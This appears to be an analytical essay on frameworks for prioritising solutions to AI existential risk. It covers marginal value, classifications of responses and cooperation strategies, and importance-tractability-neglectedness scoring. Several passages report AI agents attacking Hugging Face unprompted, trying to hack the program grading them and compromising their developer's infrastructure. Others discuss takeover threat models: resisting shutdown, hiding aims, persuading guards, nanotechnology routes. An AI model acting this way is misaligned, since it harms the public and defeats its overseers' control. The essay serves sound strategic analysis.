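# Strategic frameworks for choosing among solutions to AI existential risk

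## What has to be chosen, and the terms needed to discuss it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed more ways to lower that risk than anyone can fund or attend to at once. A strategic framework is a method for comparing these options, such as a research grant and a treaty, and choosing among them.

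Two imaginary cases show the kind of choice at issue. A foundation has $100 million to give away. A government has one year in which its ministers and senior officials can give AI their sustained attention, before an election or some other crisis takes that attention elsewhere. Either of them could back any of these:

- alignment research, which is technical work on getting AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people in charge of them;
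- a verified international slowdown, in which the countries building advanced AI agree to develop it more slowly and can check that the others are doing so;
- defensive technology, such as software that finds and repairs security flaws before attackers can use them;
- training new researchers, through courses, fellowships and supervised projects;
- methods for checking compliance with AI agreements, for instance ways to monitor large collections of chips, or outside inspectors who work inside a company.

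The foundation could start funding alignment research immediately. If each researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computing, its money would pay for 200 years of one person's work. It could not buy an international slowdown, because only governments can sign such an agreement, but it could support the people who draft the terms. A year of ministers' attention might be enough for the government to open negotiations, but it would do little for alignment research beyond securing some funding.

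### Basic terms

An AI system's capabilities are what it can do, such as writing software, planning a project or breaking into a computer network. Alignment concerns what the system tries to do with those capabilities, and a system can become more capable without becoming better aligned. Direct safety work is technical research on making AI systems themselves safe, especially alignment research.

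Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, counts a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be one person, an institution or humanity as a whole. A system perfectly aligned with a terrorist would meet this definition and still endanger other people, so even successful alignment research cannot remove the whole risk.

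Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. Researchers disagree about where the threshold for AGI lies. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and scores AI systems from 0 to 100 per cent on the kinds of test psychologists give people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, which would make the human level an arbitrary and rather narrow target. The dispute matters in practice because anyone with a plan for the years "before AGI" needs to know what would count as reaching it.

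Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AI transforms the world. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. These are separate questions, though people often confuse them. A forecaster can expect AGI within three years and a slow takeoff after it, or AGI in 2050 and a takeoff lasting weeks. Much of the disagreement about takeoff concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. The mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility in the 1960s and called it an "intelligence explosion".

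### Why advanced AI might be an existential risk

Burden's summary of the classic argument has three steps. First, progress in AI leads to a superintelligence that pursues goals and can overpower everyone else. Second, almost any goal gives such a system reasons to gather resources and to stop people switching it off, because both would help it achieve that goal. This is called instrumental convergence. Third, building such a system therefore ends in catastrophe unless its designers take great care. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's example is a machine designed to make as many paperclips as possible. It has no malice towards people, but it could use the planet's material and would make more paperclips without human interference. The main reason to doubt the argument is that the second step concerns the range of possible designs, whereas engineers pick particular ones. The researcher Ben Garfinkel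 compared this to aeroplanes. Most combinations of open and closed windows leave at least one open, but manufacturers do not build planes that fly with open windows. If progress is gradual, developers can also watch weaker systems misbehave and correct the design before stronger ones exist.

Burden replied that a system might become good at deception suddenly, even if everything else about it improved gradually, and could then hide its aims until it was strong enough to act on them. Events in 2026 gave some support to both sides. In July a large group of agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the rival company Anthropic, added that the agents had tried to hack into the program that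 graded their work. OpenAI reacted much as one would expect from Garfinkel's argument. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training and tighter controls afterwards. The hopeful reading is that the warning came from systems too weak to do lasting harm. But OpenAI learned only afterwards that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, and correcting problems after the fact doesn't help if the first serious failure leaves no chance to recover.

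Other critics reject the subject altogether. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his reasoning, the investor Marc Andreessen holds that claims about AI destroying humanity are untestable and therefore speculation rather than science. That is a good reason for wide error bars, but hardly for a probability of zero. A more practical objection is the distraction argument, one of three that *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyses. It is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. This objection concerns the best use of scarce attention, and a framework that counts only existential risk does not answer it.

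### Expected value and marginal value

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a $100 million programme on methods for checking compliance has a 40 per cent chance of success, that success would lower existential risk by 2 percentage points, and that failure would change nothing. The programme's expected value is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0, or a reduction in risk of 0.8 percentage points.

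Marginal value is the good done by one more unit of work or money, given what people are already spending. It usually falls as spending rises, because the first funders take the best projects. The figures below are invented. Each is the expected reduction in existential risk, in percentage points, from spending another $100 million.

| Block of $100 million | Alignment research | Methods for checking compliance |
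|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Second | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Fourth | 0.25 | 0.1 |

Now suppose that other donors have already paid for three blocks of alignment research and none of compliance checking. Alignment research is the solution that matters most, because it has lowered the risk by 3.5 points, while all four blocks of checking together would lower it by only 1.5. But the next dollar would do more good in checking, because the foundation's $100 million would lower the risk by 0.8 points there and by only 0.25 in alignment research. The next donor should also choose checking (0.4 points against 0.25), and the donor after that should choose alignment research (0.25 against 0.2).

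The first question can be nearly useless when several safeguards are all necessary. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) lists five ways AI could kill everyone: deliberate killing by states, by other institutions, by individuals or by the AI itself, and killing that nobody intended. Humanity has to avoid all five, so a donor learns much more from hearing which one has the fewest people working to prevent it than from hearing which one is the most important.

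Real options are harder to compare than the columns of a table suggest, because their value may not rise steadily with effort. Half a treaty may be worth nothing, so the value of effort on a slowdown can stay near zero for a long time and then jump. The options also depend on one another. Amodei wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when AI models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment work. On that view, a slowdown has little value without alignment research. A slowdown also wouldn't last long if nobody could check it, and Amodei called placing outside evaluators inside each company the key step for verifying any commitment on pace.

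Resources also move to other uses when someone restricts one use. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments, after early evidence that it might have critical cyberattack abilities. Over the next week, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the training workloads that the company analysed, but increased use by other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop. This was one week at one company, and the restriction may still have succeeded, since its purpose was to secure Astra rather than to save computing power. But anyone who values a limit on AI development by the activity it stops should subtract the activity that starts elsewhere as a result. The same correction applies to a grant that merely replaces money another donor would have given.

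### Who is choosing

A donor, a researcher, a company and a government can all apply the same framework correctly and reach different decisions. The donor's resource, money, is the easiest to divide. The foundation could split its $100 million five ways and change the split next year.

A researcher has only one career and is better at some kinds of work than others. In the invented table, the next block of chip monitoring is worth 3.2 times as much as the next block of alignment research. A researcher who is five times as productive in alignment as in chip monitoring should therefore stay in alignment, even while advising every donor to fund monitoring.

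Companies can act on their own systems at once, without a grant or a treaty, and what they do affects their rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that a leading company has more power to pull others towards safer practice, but that by being ahead it also speeds up the whole field. He continued to oppose a pause, in part because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The critic Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already asked whether the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. That does not make Amodei's proposals wrong, but it does mean that a company considers its own revenue and market position, which a foundation need not do. Amodei himself recommended coordinated pacing partly because developers could do the safety work without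 giving up commercial advantage.

Governments can compel companies to act and can make binding agreements with other governments, but they are slow. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that the US Congress can take several years to act, and that another year or two of progress might produce AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". This is a reason for the government with a single year of attention to use powers that officials already hold, or to start talks that a successor can continue, rather than attempt a comprehensive new law.

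### Why the choice is pressing in December 2026

AI companies expect their systems to take over much of AI research soon. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also wrote that it did not yet know a safe route to full recursive self-improvement, and could not assume that work on alignment and safety would keep pace. At Anthropic, the pace of AI research had doubled by October, according to the non-profit evaluator METR, though *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the true figure could be anywhere from a 30 per cent speed-up to a tripling. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic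 in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily narrow that range. Some doubt that progress is this fast. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from benchmarks with OpenAI's data on its own research work. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those that OpenAI had measured. Even if Naam is right and OpenAI misses its date by a year, a foundation that starts a two-year training programme now will have its first graduates only shortly before the automated researcher arrives.

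### What a framework has to supply

A useful framework starts with a list of options, because a solution that isn't listed can't be chosen. It also needs criteria for comparing them, and people may disagree here about values as much as about facts. For example, Amodei counts the diseases that AI might cure as a reason against stopping AI development, while someone who cares only about preventing extinction would accept a much longer delay.

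Anyone making the choice must also do so before the uncertainty is resolved. METR's range for Anthropic runs from a 30 per cent speed-up, which would fit two years of progress at the old rate into about eighteen months, to a tripling, which would fit it into eight. The training programme might look reasonable in the first case and much too late in the second. The foundation could average over the whole range, or look for an option that does tolerably well at both ends, even if it is the best choice at neither.

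## Sorting solutions by kind and by the cooperation they need

Sotala and Yampolskiy tried to list every major kind of response to the risk from AGI in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2013; journal version 2015). The 2013 version cites more than 250 works. They sorted the proposals by what each one acts on. Societal proposals act on people and institutions, for example through laws and treaties. External constraints limit an AI from outside, for example by keeping it off the internet. Internal constraints are features of the AI's own design that make it safe or easier to control. Both kinds of constraint are design responses because they act on the AI system.

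Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, had earlier sorted responses by how many people must cooperate for them to work (Yudkowsky 2007). Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) included his chapter on AI in their book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. A donor can use Sotala and Yampolskiy's classification to check a list of options for gaps, and Yudkowsky's to help answer the harder question of whether an option can succeed if other people refuse to take part.

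### Responses that act on society

The simplest societal response is to do nothing. Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that this makes sense only for someone who is confident that AGI is very remote, that it poses no major risk, that little useful work is possible yet, or that the end of humanity would not matter. They rejected all four positions. They noted that experts disagree so much about when AGI will arrive that nobody should be sure it is either far away or near.

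Of the societal responses, they liked regulation best. The most detailed plan they found was for a treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether a line of research gave reasonable cause for concern. If it did, every member state would have to regulate or temporarily prohibit it. Their main worry was that AGI offers a large military and economic advantage, so a country that limits its own research gives its rivals a reason to speed up. Secret AGI projects would also be harder to detect than nuclear weapons programmes, though cutting-edge work needs large investments that outsiders might notice. They still supported regulation, because governments have regulated many technologies internationally and an AGI arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible outcomes.

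Another group of proposals would fit AGIs into existing institutions. The economist Robin Hanson suggested making them law-abiding enough to respect human property. People might then live on their wealth, as pensioners do, even if nobody needed their work. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied with the example of Britain's working horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine arrived. The horses could have kept their jobs at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have covered their feed. AGIs could also respect property rights and still talk people into ruinous trades. Enforcing the law against a powerful AGI would take other AGIs that were already safe, so Hanson's proposal depends on someone first working out how to design safe AGIs.

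They did not think a permanent ban on AGI was viable, because they knew of no society that had given up such a widely useful technology for good. One idea from this group, regulating chip factories, looks more practical now than it did then. The writer Gwern Branwen had observed that progress in computer chips depends on a few expensive factories, which governments could easily regulate and nobody could build in secret. The same concentration would help inspectors check an AI agreement by tracking chips.

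### Responses that act on the AI

External constraints include running an AI on an isolated computer, restricting the questions people may ask it, and including test questions with known answers to catch it lying. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought such measures worthwhile as a first line of defence, especially for a team that built AGI unexpectedly and had not planned its security. They did not expect the measures to contain a superintelligence, which might persuade its guards to let it out. Constraints also make an AI less useful to its owner, so competition gives developers a reason to loosen them.

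One internal constraint is to build an Oracle AI, which only answers questions. However, its owner can easily turn it into a system that acts. Financial firms, for example, already let software trade within fractions of a second because waiting for a human to approve each trade would be too slow. Value learning is a more ambitious constraint, in which the AI starts out uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behaviour. This is difficult because people's wants change and conflict with one another. An addict, for example, may want a drug and also want not to want it.

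They were much more sceptical of simply rewarding an AI for good behaviour, because it might behave well in every test and then quite differently in a situation the tests did not cover. Companies now routinely use reward-based training, so this objection applies to systems people use every day.

For the medium term, Sotala and Yampolskiy judged five approaches promising: regulation, enhancing human abilities (above all by copying human minds into computers), confinement, Oracle AI, and motivational weaknesses, such as a goal so easy to satisfy that the AI would gain little from seizing more resources. For the long term they preferred value learning. They thought an AI designed to resemble the human mind would be less reliable but perhaps easier to build. Formal verification, or proving mathematically that a program has some property, could support either approach.

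Sotala and Yampolskiy's reason for separating the two periods matters more than their lists, some of which are now out of date. They held that a real solution must make nearly all AGIs safe or prevent the unsafe ones from doing much harm. Confinement, Oracle AI and motivational weaknesses can help a careful team build a safer AGI, but they do not stop a careless team elsewhere.

### Why a solution should work at either speed

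Sotala and Yampolskiy called a takeoff hard if an AGI would gain effective control of the world within a few years or less. In a soft takeoff, AGIs also become far more powerful than people, but slowly enough for people to keep correcting them along the way. Other writers had reserved "hard" for takeoffs lasting months or less, but Sotala and Yampolskiy widened the term because even a few years might be too short for society to react.

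A hard takeoff leaves little time to fix mistakes. Any plan in which AIs learn human values gradually, by working alongside people, fails if an AI takes control before it has learned them. Hanson's plan fails too, because a small group of AGIs could take over before the law constrained them. But a soft takeoff would allow many AGIs to compete, and the winners might be those least held back by respect for human values. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore wanted a solution, or a combination of solutions, that would work in both cases.

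Sotala and Yampolskiy also warned that a takeoff could start soft and turn hard. Suppose AI does its share of research almost instantly, so that the human share sets the pace. Cutting the human share from all the work to half doubles the speed, which might seem manageable. Cutting it from half to 1 per cent then multiplies the speed by 50. (They put this second jump at 99 times, but the arithmetic gives 50.) METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was a doubling in the pace of research, which is about what one would see either in a takeoff that stayed soft or early in one that later turned hard.

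### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

Yudkowsky divided strategies into three groups:

- A local strategy needs enough will, talent and money in one place to complete a specific task.
- A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some large existing group to act, such as most of a country's voters or most countries in the United Nations.
- A unanimous strategy needs everyone to cooperate, because a single defector or small group can defeat it with catastrophic results.

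He considered unanimous strategies unworkable. Majoritarian ones could work for people with decades to devote to them, but he warned that history books include the few movements that succeeded and omit the many that failed. He thought local strategies were usually the most plausible. Raising $100 million is hard, he wrote, but vastly easier than achieving a global political change. The foundation in the earlier example already has its $100 million, so by this argument it should first look for a task it can complete with that money.

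That advice is useful only if such a task exists, which depends on what AI is like. Yudkowsky used the term "friendly" for an AI that benefits people and does not harm them. This is stricter than alignment, since an AI aligned with a terrorist is not friendly. He described four possible situations, which differ in how much damage one hostile AI can do and in how well friendly AIs can protect people from it.

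| What a hostile AI can do | What friendly AIs can do | Strategy that could work |
|---|---|---|
| The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself | A majority of friendly AIs can protect people from a few hostile ones | Majoritarian: make most AIs friendly |
| The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself | A single friendly AI, together with human institutions, can hold off any number of hostile ones | Local and easy: build one friendly AI |
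| The first AI past some threshold, if hostile, can wipe out humanity | The first AI past that threshold, if friendly, can stop hostile AIs from appearing or from doing harm | Local and difficult: make the first AI friendly |
| A single AI can destroy humanity despite the efforts of friendly ones | No AI can stop people from building one AI after another | Unanimous: nobody may ever build a hostile AI |

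Yudkowsky compared the last situation to dealing cards from a deck, where anyone who keeps dealing will eventually turn over the ace of clubs. He thought this balance of abilities was unlikely and was glad of it, because he saw no way for humanity to survive it.

### The first-mover effect

The local and difficult strategy applies when there is a first-mover effect, meaning that the first AI to cross some threshold of ability determines the outcome for everyone. Yudkowsky's precedent was humans, who ended up with all the technology because they got there slightly earlier than their close relatives, chimpanzees.

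He gave three examples of how an AI might become a first mover. In one, an AI begins to improve itself and reaches superintelligence within weeks, while other projects are too few and too far behind to catch up. In another, two AIs are almost equally advanced, but the leader develops molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) a few hours before its rival and uses it to disable the rival's research. In the last, an AI takes over the computers on the internet and prevents every other AI from using them.

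The self-improvement example rests on an analogy with a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, the process dies out, and one initial improvement produces about 1,667 in total (1/(1 − 0.9994)). If each leads to 1.0006 further improvements, the process keeps growing. Yudkowsky used these figures to show how a tiny change in ability could make an enormous difference to the result.

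The example is less alarming once we account for time. At 1.0006, the number of improvements in each round takes about 1,156 rounds to double. That is 19 hours if a round lasts a minute, but 22 years if a round lasts a week because each improvement needs a new training run. An AI that crosses the threshold therefore becomes a first mover only if it also improves quickly enough to finish before anyone else crosses.

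### Preparing for the worse case

Yudkowsky believed that sharp jumps in intelligence were more likely than not, but this was not his only reason for preparing for them. He also argued that people should avoid a strategy that fails catastrophically if its main assumption is wrong. A plan designed for slow progress fails in this way if there is a first mover, because the first hostile AI ends the process before most developers have learned how to build friendly ones. If researchers instead plan for a first mover and progress turns out to be slow, they could switch to helping most developers make their AIs friendly.

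How far to follow this rule depends on how much the stronger bridge costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that work aimed at a first mover succeeds 20 per cent of the time if there is one and 60 per cent of the time if there is not. A plan for gradual progress succeeds 80 per cent of the time if progress is gradual and never if there is a first mover. If *p* is the probability of a first mover, the cautious work is better when:

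0.2*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) > 0.8(1 − *p*)

This is true when *p* is above 0.5. If the cautious work succeeded 75 per cent of the time under gradual progress, instead of 60, it would be the better choice for any *p* above 0.2. So someone who thinks a first mover is fairly unlikely can still agree with Yudkowsky, but only if preparing for one takes little away from preparing for gradual progress.

It may take away more than he expected. Friendly AI, as he conceived it, had to preserve a precise goal through repeated rounds of self-improvement, and he judged neural networks poorly suited to this because nobody can see how they reach their decisions. Developers went on to build today's leading systems out of neural networks, so research on a more transparent kind of AI may be of little use to those developers. He did foresee this problem, and his nightmare was that the field would end up with powerful,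 mature techniques that nobody could make friendly without redoing decades of work.

### Placing the five sample options

The table below combines the two classifications. An option can appear more than once because it may take only one group to develop it but many groups to use it effectively.

| | Local | Majoritarian | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal response | Training new researchers; developing defensive technology; developing methods for checking compliance | Installing defensive technology widely; inspections that most developers accept; a verified slowdown that can survive a few defectors | A verified slowdown that one defector could ruin |
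| External constraint | One company confines its own AI | Most companies confine theirs | Every company confines its own |
| Internal design | Alignment research; making the first AI friendly | Most developers use the results of alignment research | Every developer uses them |

The foundation could pay for the first stage of every option except the slowdown by itself, but that stage may not be enough. Alignment research belongs in the local column only if one friendly AI is enough to protect everyone, as in the two local situations that Yudkowsky described. Otherwise its results do little good until most developers adopt them, and a developer in a hurry may not. External constraints also depend on wide adoption. Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that confinement would solve the general problem only if every successful AGI project used it, at least until someone had built safe AGIs. So a technical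 solution may need as much cooperation as a treaty, and a grant to a laboratory does not secure that cooperation.

Defensive technology fits awkwardly into the rows because it acts on the things an attacker might target, such as hospital computers or power grids. It appears here as a societal response because no other row suits it better. Unlike a slowdown, it brings partial benefits when only some people adopt it. A hospital that repairs its software is safer even if a nearby hospital does not. But such repairs would help little if one hostile AI could overwhelm everyone.

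How much cooperation a slowdown needs depends on who can build dangerous AI. Yudkowsky classed slowing a technology as a difficult task that requires a majority to cooperate. He thought halting one tends to require unanimity and be impossible, although he has since come to support an international halt. His categories describe what share of a group must agree, but not how large the group is. Getting every programmer in the world to agree is hopeless. If only a few governments control the necessary chips, a unanimous agreement would still be hard to reach, but countries have made agreements of that size before.

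Methods for checking compliance are therefore more valuable than their place in the local column suggests. Better checking could let a slowdown survive attempts to cheat, because the other parties would find out in time to respond. Sotala and Yampolskiy described a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman to use AI systems as inspectors. Such an inspector could have full access to a country's secrets but be able to report only evidence of a violation. One group could develop the inspector, but it would be useful only if rival governments trusted it.

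Training new researchers affects the risk only through the work they go on to do. A foundation that believes in a first-mover effect should therefore train people for the project most likely to build the first AGI. One that expects gradual progress would also want graduates in government and in companies that lag behind on safety.

### How the case for local technical work looks in 2026

Yudkowsky's preferred local task was to make the first AGI friendly. Sotala and Yampolskiy also named research into safe AGI as the primary solution, but their view is not fully independent of his, because Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that also supported Yudkowsky's work.

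Events have not matched one version of the first-mover effect, in which a single project gets far ahead of a few competitors. OpenAI has its automated research intern, AI has made research at Anthropic considerably faster, and neither company can stop the other. Google and developers in China are also building advanced models.

Progress has also been gradual. OpenAI gave itself eighteen months to get from its intern to an automated researcher, and the company had time to correct its mistakes after the attack on Hugging Face. Yudkowsky himself said the right response to gradual progress is to work on making most AIs friendly. He suggested laws that would require developers to report how they keep their AIs friendly, or penalise those whose AIs cause damage.

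Unfortunately, he also thought that majoritarian strategies take decades, and OpenAI's target date is March 2028. However, the relevant majority may be small. A handful of companies build the most capable systems, and Amodei thinks a company in the lead can pull others towards safer practice. Getting most of these companies to adopt a safety method is much easier than winning over most of the world's voters.

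Yudkowsky's best defence is his example of two nearly level AIs. The leader solves a key problem in biology three days before its rival, but reaches nanotechnology only six hours before. It still wins if six hours is long enough to disable the rival's research. The outcome depends on whether the leader's advantage lasts longer than the time it needs to stop everyone else. Close competition between laboratories is evidence that the advantage would be short, but it doesn't show how quickly a superintelligence could act. No one has observed that, because no AI has yet crossed the threshold. A few years of steady progress below the threshold would look much the same whether or not there was a first-mover effect above it.

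The main reason to doubt this defence is that stopping a rival requires action in the physical world, which could be slow. Yudkowsky's imagined route to nanotechnology took about a week. The AI would email designs to a commercial laboratory that makes DNA to order, then persuade or pay someone to mix the contents of the vials. He presented this as something he had thought of, not as a forecast. If the AI needed to build factories or run long experiments instead, it might take years, and a rival three months behind would have plenty of time to catch up.

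The evidence from 2026 is therefore a good reason not to stake everything on the first AGI, but it is too weak to rule out a first mover that settles everything. Alignment research is still sensible in either case if it concerns the kind of system that developers are building. The foundation should then spend part of its money on getting developers to use the results, which will matter a great deal unless a first mover does settle everything.

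### What later classifications add

Neither of these early schemes gives a company much practical guidance on what to do. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) is more specific. It draws 831 mitigations, meaning actions that make a risk less likely or less harmful, from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025, including government guidance, academic reports and a proposed California law. It sorts all but 16 of the mitigations into four categories and 23 subcategories.

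| Category | Mitigations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | Testing and auditing; releasing a system in stages; responding to incidents |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | Risk management; protecting whistleblowers; rules for when to stop development |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | Reporting incidents; giving outside evaluators access |
| Technical and security | 101 | Protecting AI models from theft; alignment; filtering harmful content |

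The main addition is the everyday work of running an AI company safely, which includes testing each system, deciding whether to release it, watching what happens and reporting what goes wrong. Sotala and Yampolskiy said little about this work, perhaps because nobody was then running a system that seemed close to AGI. The 19 mitigations that involve outside access to AI systems also give methods for checking compliance a clearer place than they had in the older schemes.

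The categories have no obvious place for other sample options, such as an international slowdown, a programme to train new researchers or the defence of hospital computers, because the documents mostly concern organisations that develop or deploy the most capable AI. Saeri and colleagues first tried sorting mitigations in several other ways, including by who carries them out and by which risk they address. They chose to combine the stages of an AI system's life with the distinction between technical and human measures because this accommodated the most entries. The scheme does not include how many organisations must adopt a measure before it works, so a user would have to add that.

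Only 9 of the 831 mitigations concern alignment, but donors cannot infer from this that the subject is short of funds. A count of recommendations does not measure money or people, and it depends heavily on how finely each document divides its advice. Two of the 13 documents, one from the US standards agency and one from the British government, supplied 373 of the entries, or 45 per cent. Saeri and colleagues cautioned that a rarely mentioned measure is not necessarily neglected. They also did not assess the mitigations' cost or effectiveness.

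The project has since turned to laws and other official texts. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) sorts more than 1,000 governance documents by criteria including the risks and actors involved, the stage of an AI system's life and legislative status. The sorted collection could help the government with one year of attention, because copying a measure another country has already enacted should take less time than negotiating a new one.

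## Scoring solutions by importance, tractability and neglectedness

Marginal value is hard to estimate directly, so some donors break it into three factors. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem receives now.

Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, created the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework to choose which fields to fund. It wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that donors tend to look for impact only within their existing programmes. Its *Cause Selection* describes looking for fields that are strong on some mix of the three factors, without using a formula to combine them. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, later turned the framework into a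 calculation.

### How the factors multiply

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks good done per extra dollar into three ratios:

- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness cancels the two percentages and leaves good done per extra dollar. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that this is true by definition, no matter how progress depends on spending. The formula therefore predicts what more money will achieve only with a believable figure for tractability.

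The figures below are invented. "Points" are percentage points of existential risk.

| | Alignment research | Methods for checking compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in risk from solving the whole problem | 10 points | 4 points |
| Spending so far | $500 million | $20 million |
| Importance (points per 1% solved) | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Tractability (% solved per 1% more spending) | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Neglectedness (% more spending per extra $1 million) | 0.2 | 5 |
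| **Good done (points per extra $1 million)** | **0.002** | **0.016** |

Alignment research is 2.5 times as important as compliance checking here and slightly more tractable. But the next $1 million does eight times as much good in compliance checking, where it increases a small budget by 5 per cent.

Real problems can differ by factors of thousands, so 80,000 Hours uses a logarithmic scale on which two extra points mean ten times as much, and users add the scores instead of multiplying them. On this scale, compliance checking's eightfold advantage is a lead of only 1.8 points. 80,000 Hours treats a gap of 3 or less as a close call and is reasonably confident only when the gap reaches 4, a hundredfold difference. By that standard, compliance checking's lead, which is based on guesses, should not decide the choice between solutions.

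### Why marginal value falls as spending rises

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a mathematical reason in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). Suppose spending *D* solves a problem, spending any less achieves nothing, and nobody knows *D* even to the nearest factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for this uncertainty is that no range from *X* to 10*X* has more than a 30 per cent chance of containing *D*.

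On a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase covers the same distance, someone this ignorant must spread the probability widely. Cotton-Barratt approximated it as flat between the lowest plausible difficulty, *x*, and the highest, *y*. The chance of success by the time spending reaches *z* is then the share of that distance already covered:

P(*z*) = (ln *z* − ln *x*) / (ln *y* − ln *x*)

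where ln is the natural logarithm. If *x* is $10 million and *y* is $100 billion, the range contains four tenfold steps, and each adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. The first 25 points cost $90 million and the next 25 cost $900 million.

The marginal chance of success is the slope of this curve. Since the slope of ln *z* is 1/*z*, it equals:

1/(*wz*), where *w* = ln *y* − ln *x*

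In the example, *w* is about 9.2. Another $1 million adds 0.11 percentage points to the chance of success when total spending is $100 million, but only 0.011 points when it is $1 billion. If the first $1 billion has failed to solve the problem, *D* must be more than $1 billion, and the next $1 million adds roughly twice as much, 0.022 points. That is still far less than the same money would have added at the start.

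Multiplying this slope by the value of solving the problem gives importance × 1/*w* × 1/*z*. Tractability is 1/*w*, and neglectedness is 1/*z*. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, developed the model into a formula for benefit per dollar that closely resembles the three-factor framework. It also helps explain why neglectedness so often decides the result. If the plausible difficulties span a factor of 100, tractability is 0.22. If they span a factor of a trillion, it is 0.036, only six times lower, whereas spending on two problems can easily differ a thousandfold. (None of this applies to a problem that nobody can solve at any price.)

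Logarithmic returns matter a great deal to a foundation with $100 million. In the invented example, granting that sum to compliance checking would multiply spending on it by six, solve 0.08 × ln 6, or 14 per cent, of the problem, and lower existential risk by 0.57 points. The same grant to alignment research would lower it by 0.18 points, so the eightfold advantage shrinks to about threefold. The advantage of each additional dollar would vanish once spending on compliance checking reached $160 million.

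Cotton-Barratt extended the argument to whole fields, including lobbying for a range of related policies. The argument suits one-off questions, such as how to align a superintelligence, better than tasks that repeat a known step. For example, doubling the money for repairing hospital software might fix systems at about twice as many hospitals, at least until the easy ones run out. Returns can also be worse than logarithmic. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* describes a case in which some lines of research are many orders of magnitude more promising than others. Researchers who pursue the best ones first approach a ceiling, although their progress may look logarithmic for a long time.

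### What experts consider tractable

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers about both importance and tractability for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They invited 515 people, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Each respondent chose the categories they knew and said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

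- Solving the area's core problems and applying the results would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- An extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings, so the highest possible score was 25. Of the 105 areas, 76 had enough ratings to rank.

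| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 32 | Debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 |
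| 44 | Controlling access to AI models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |
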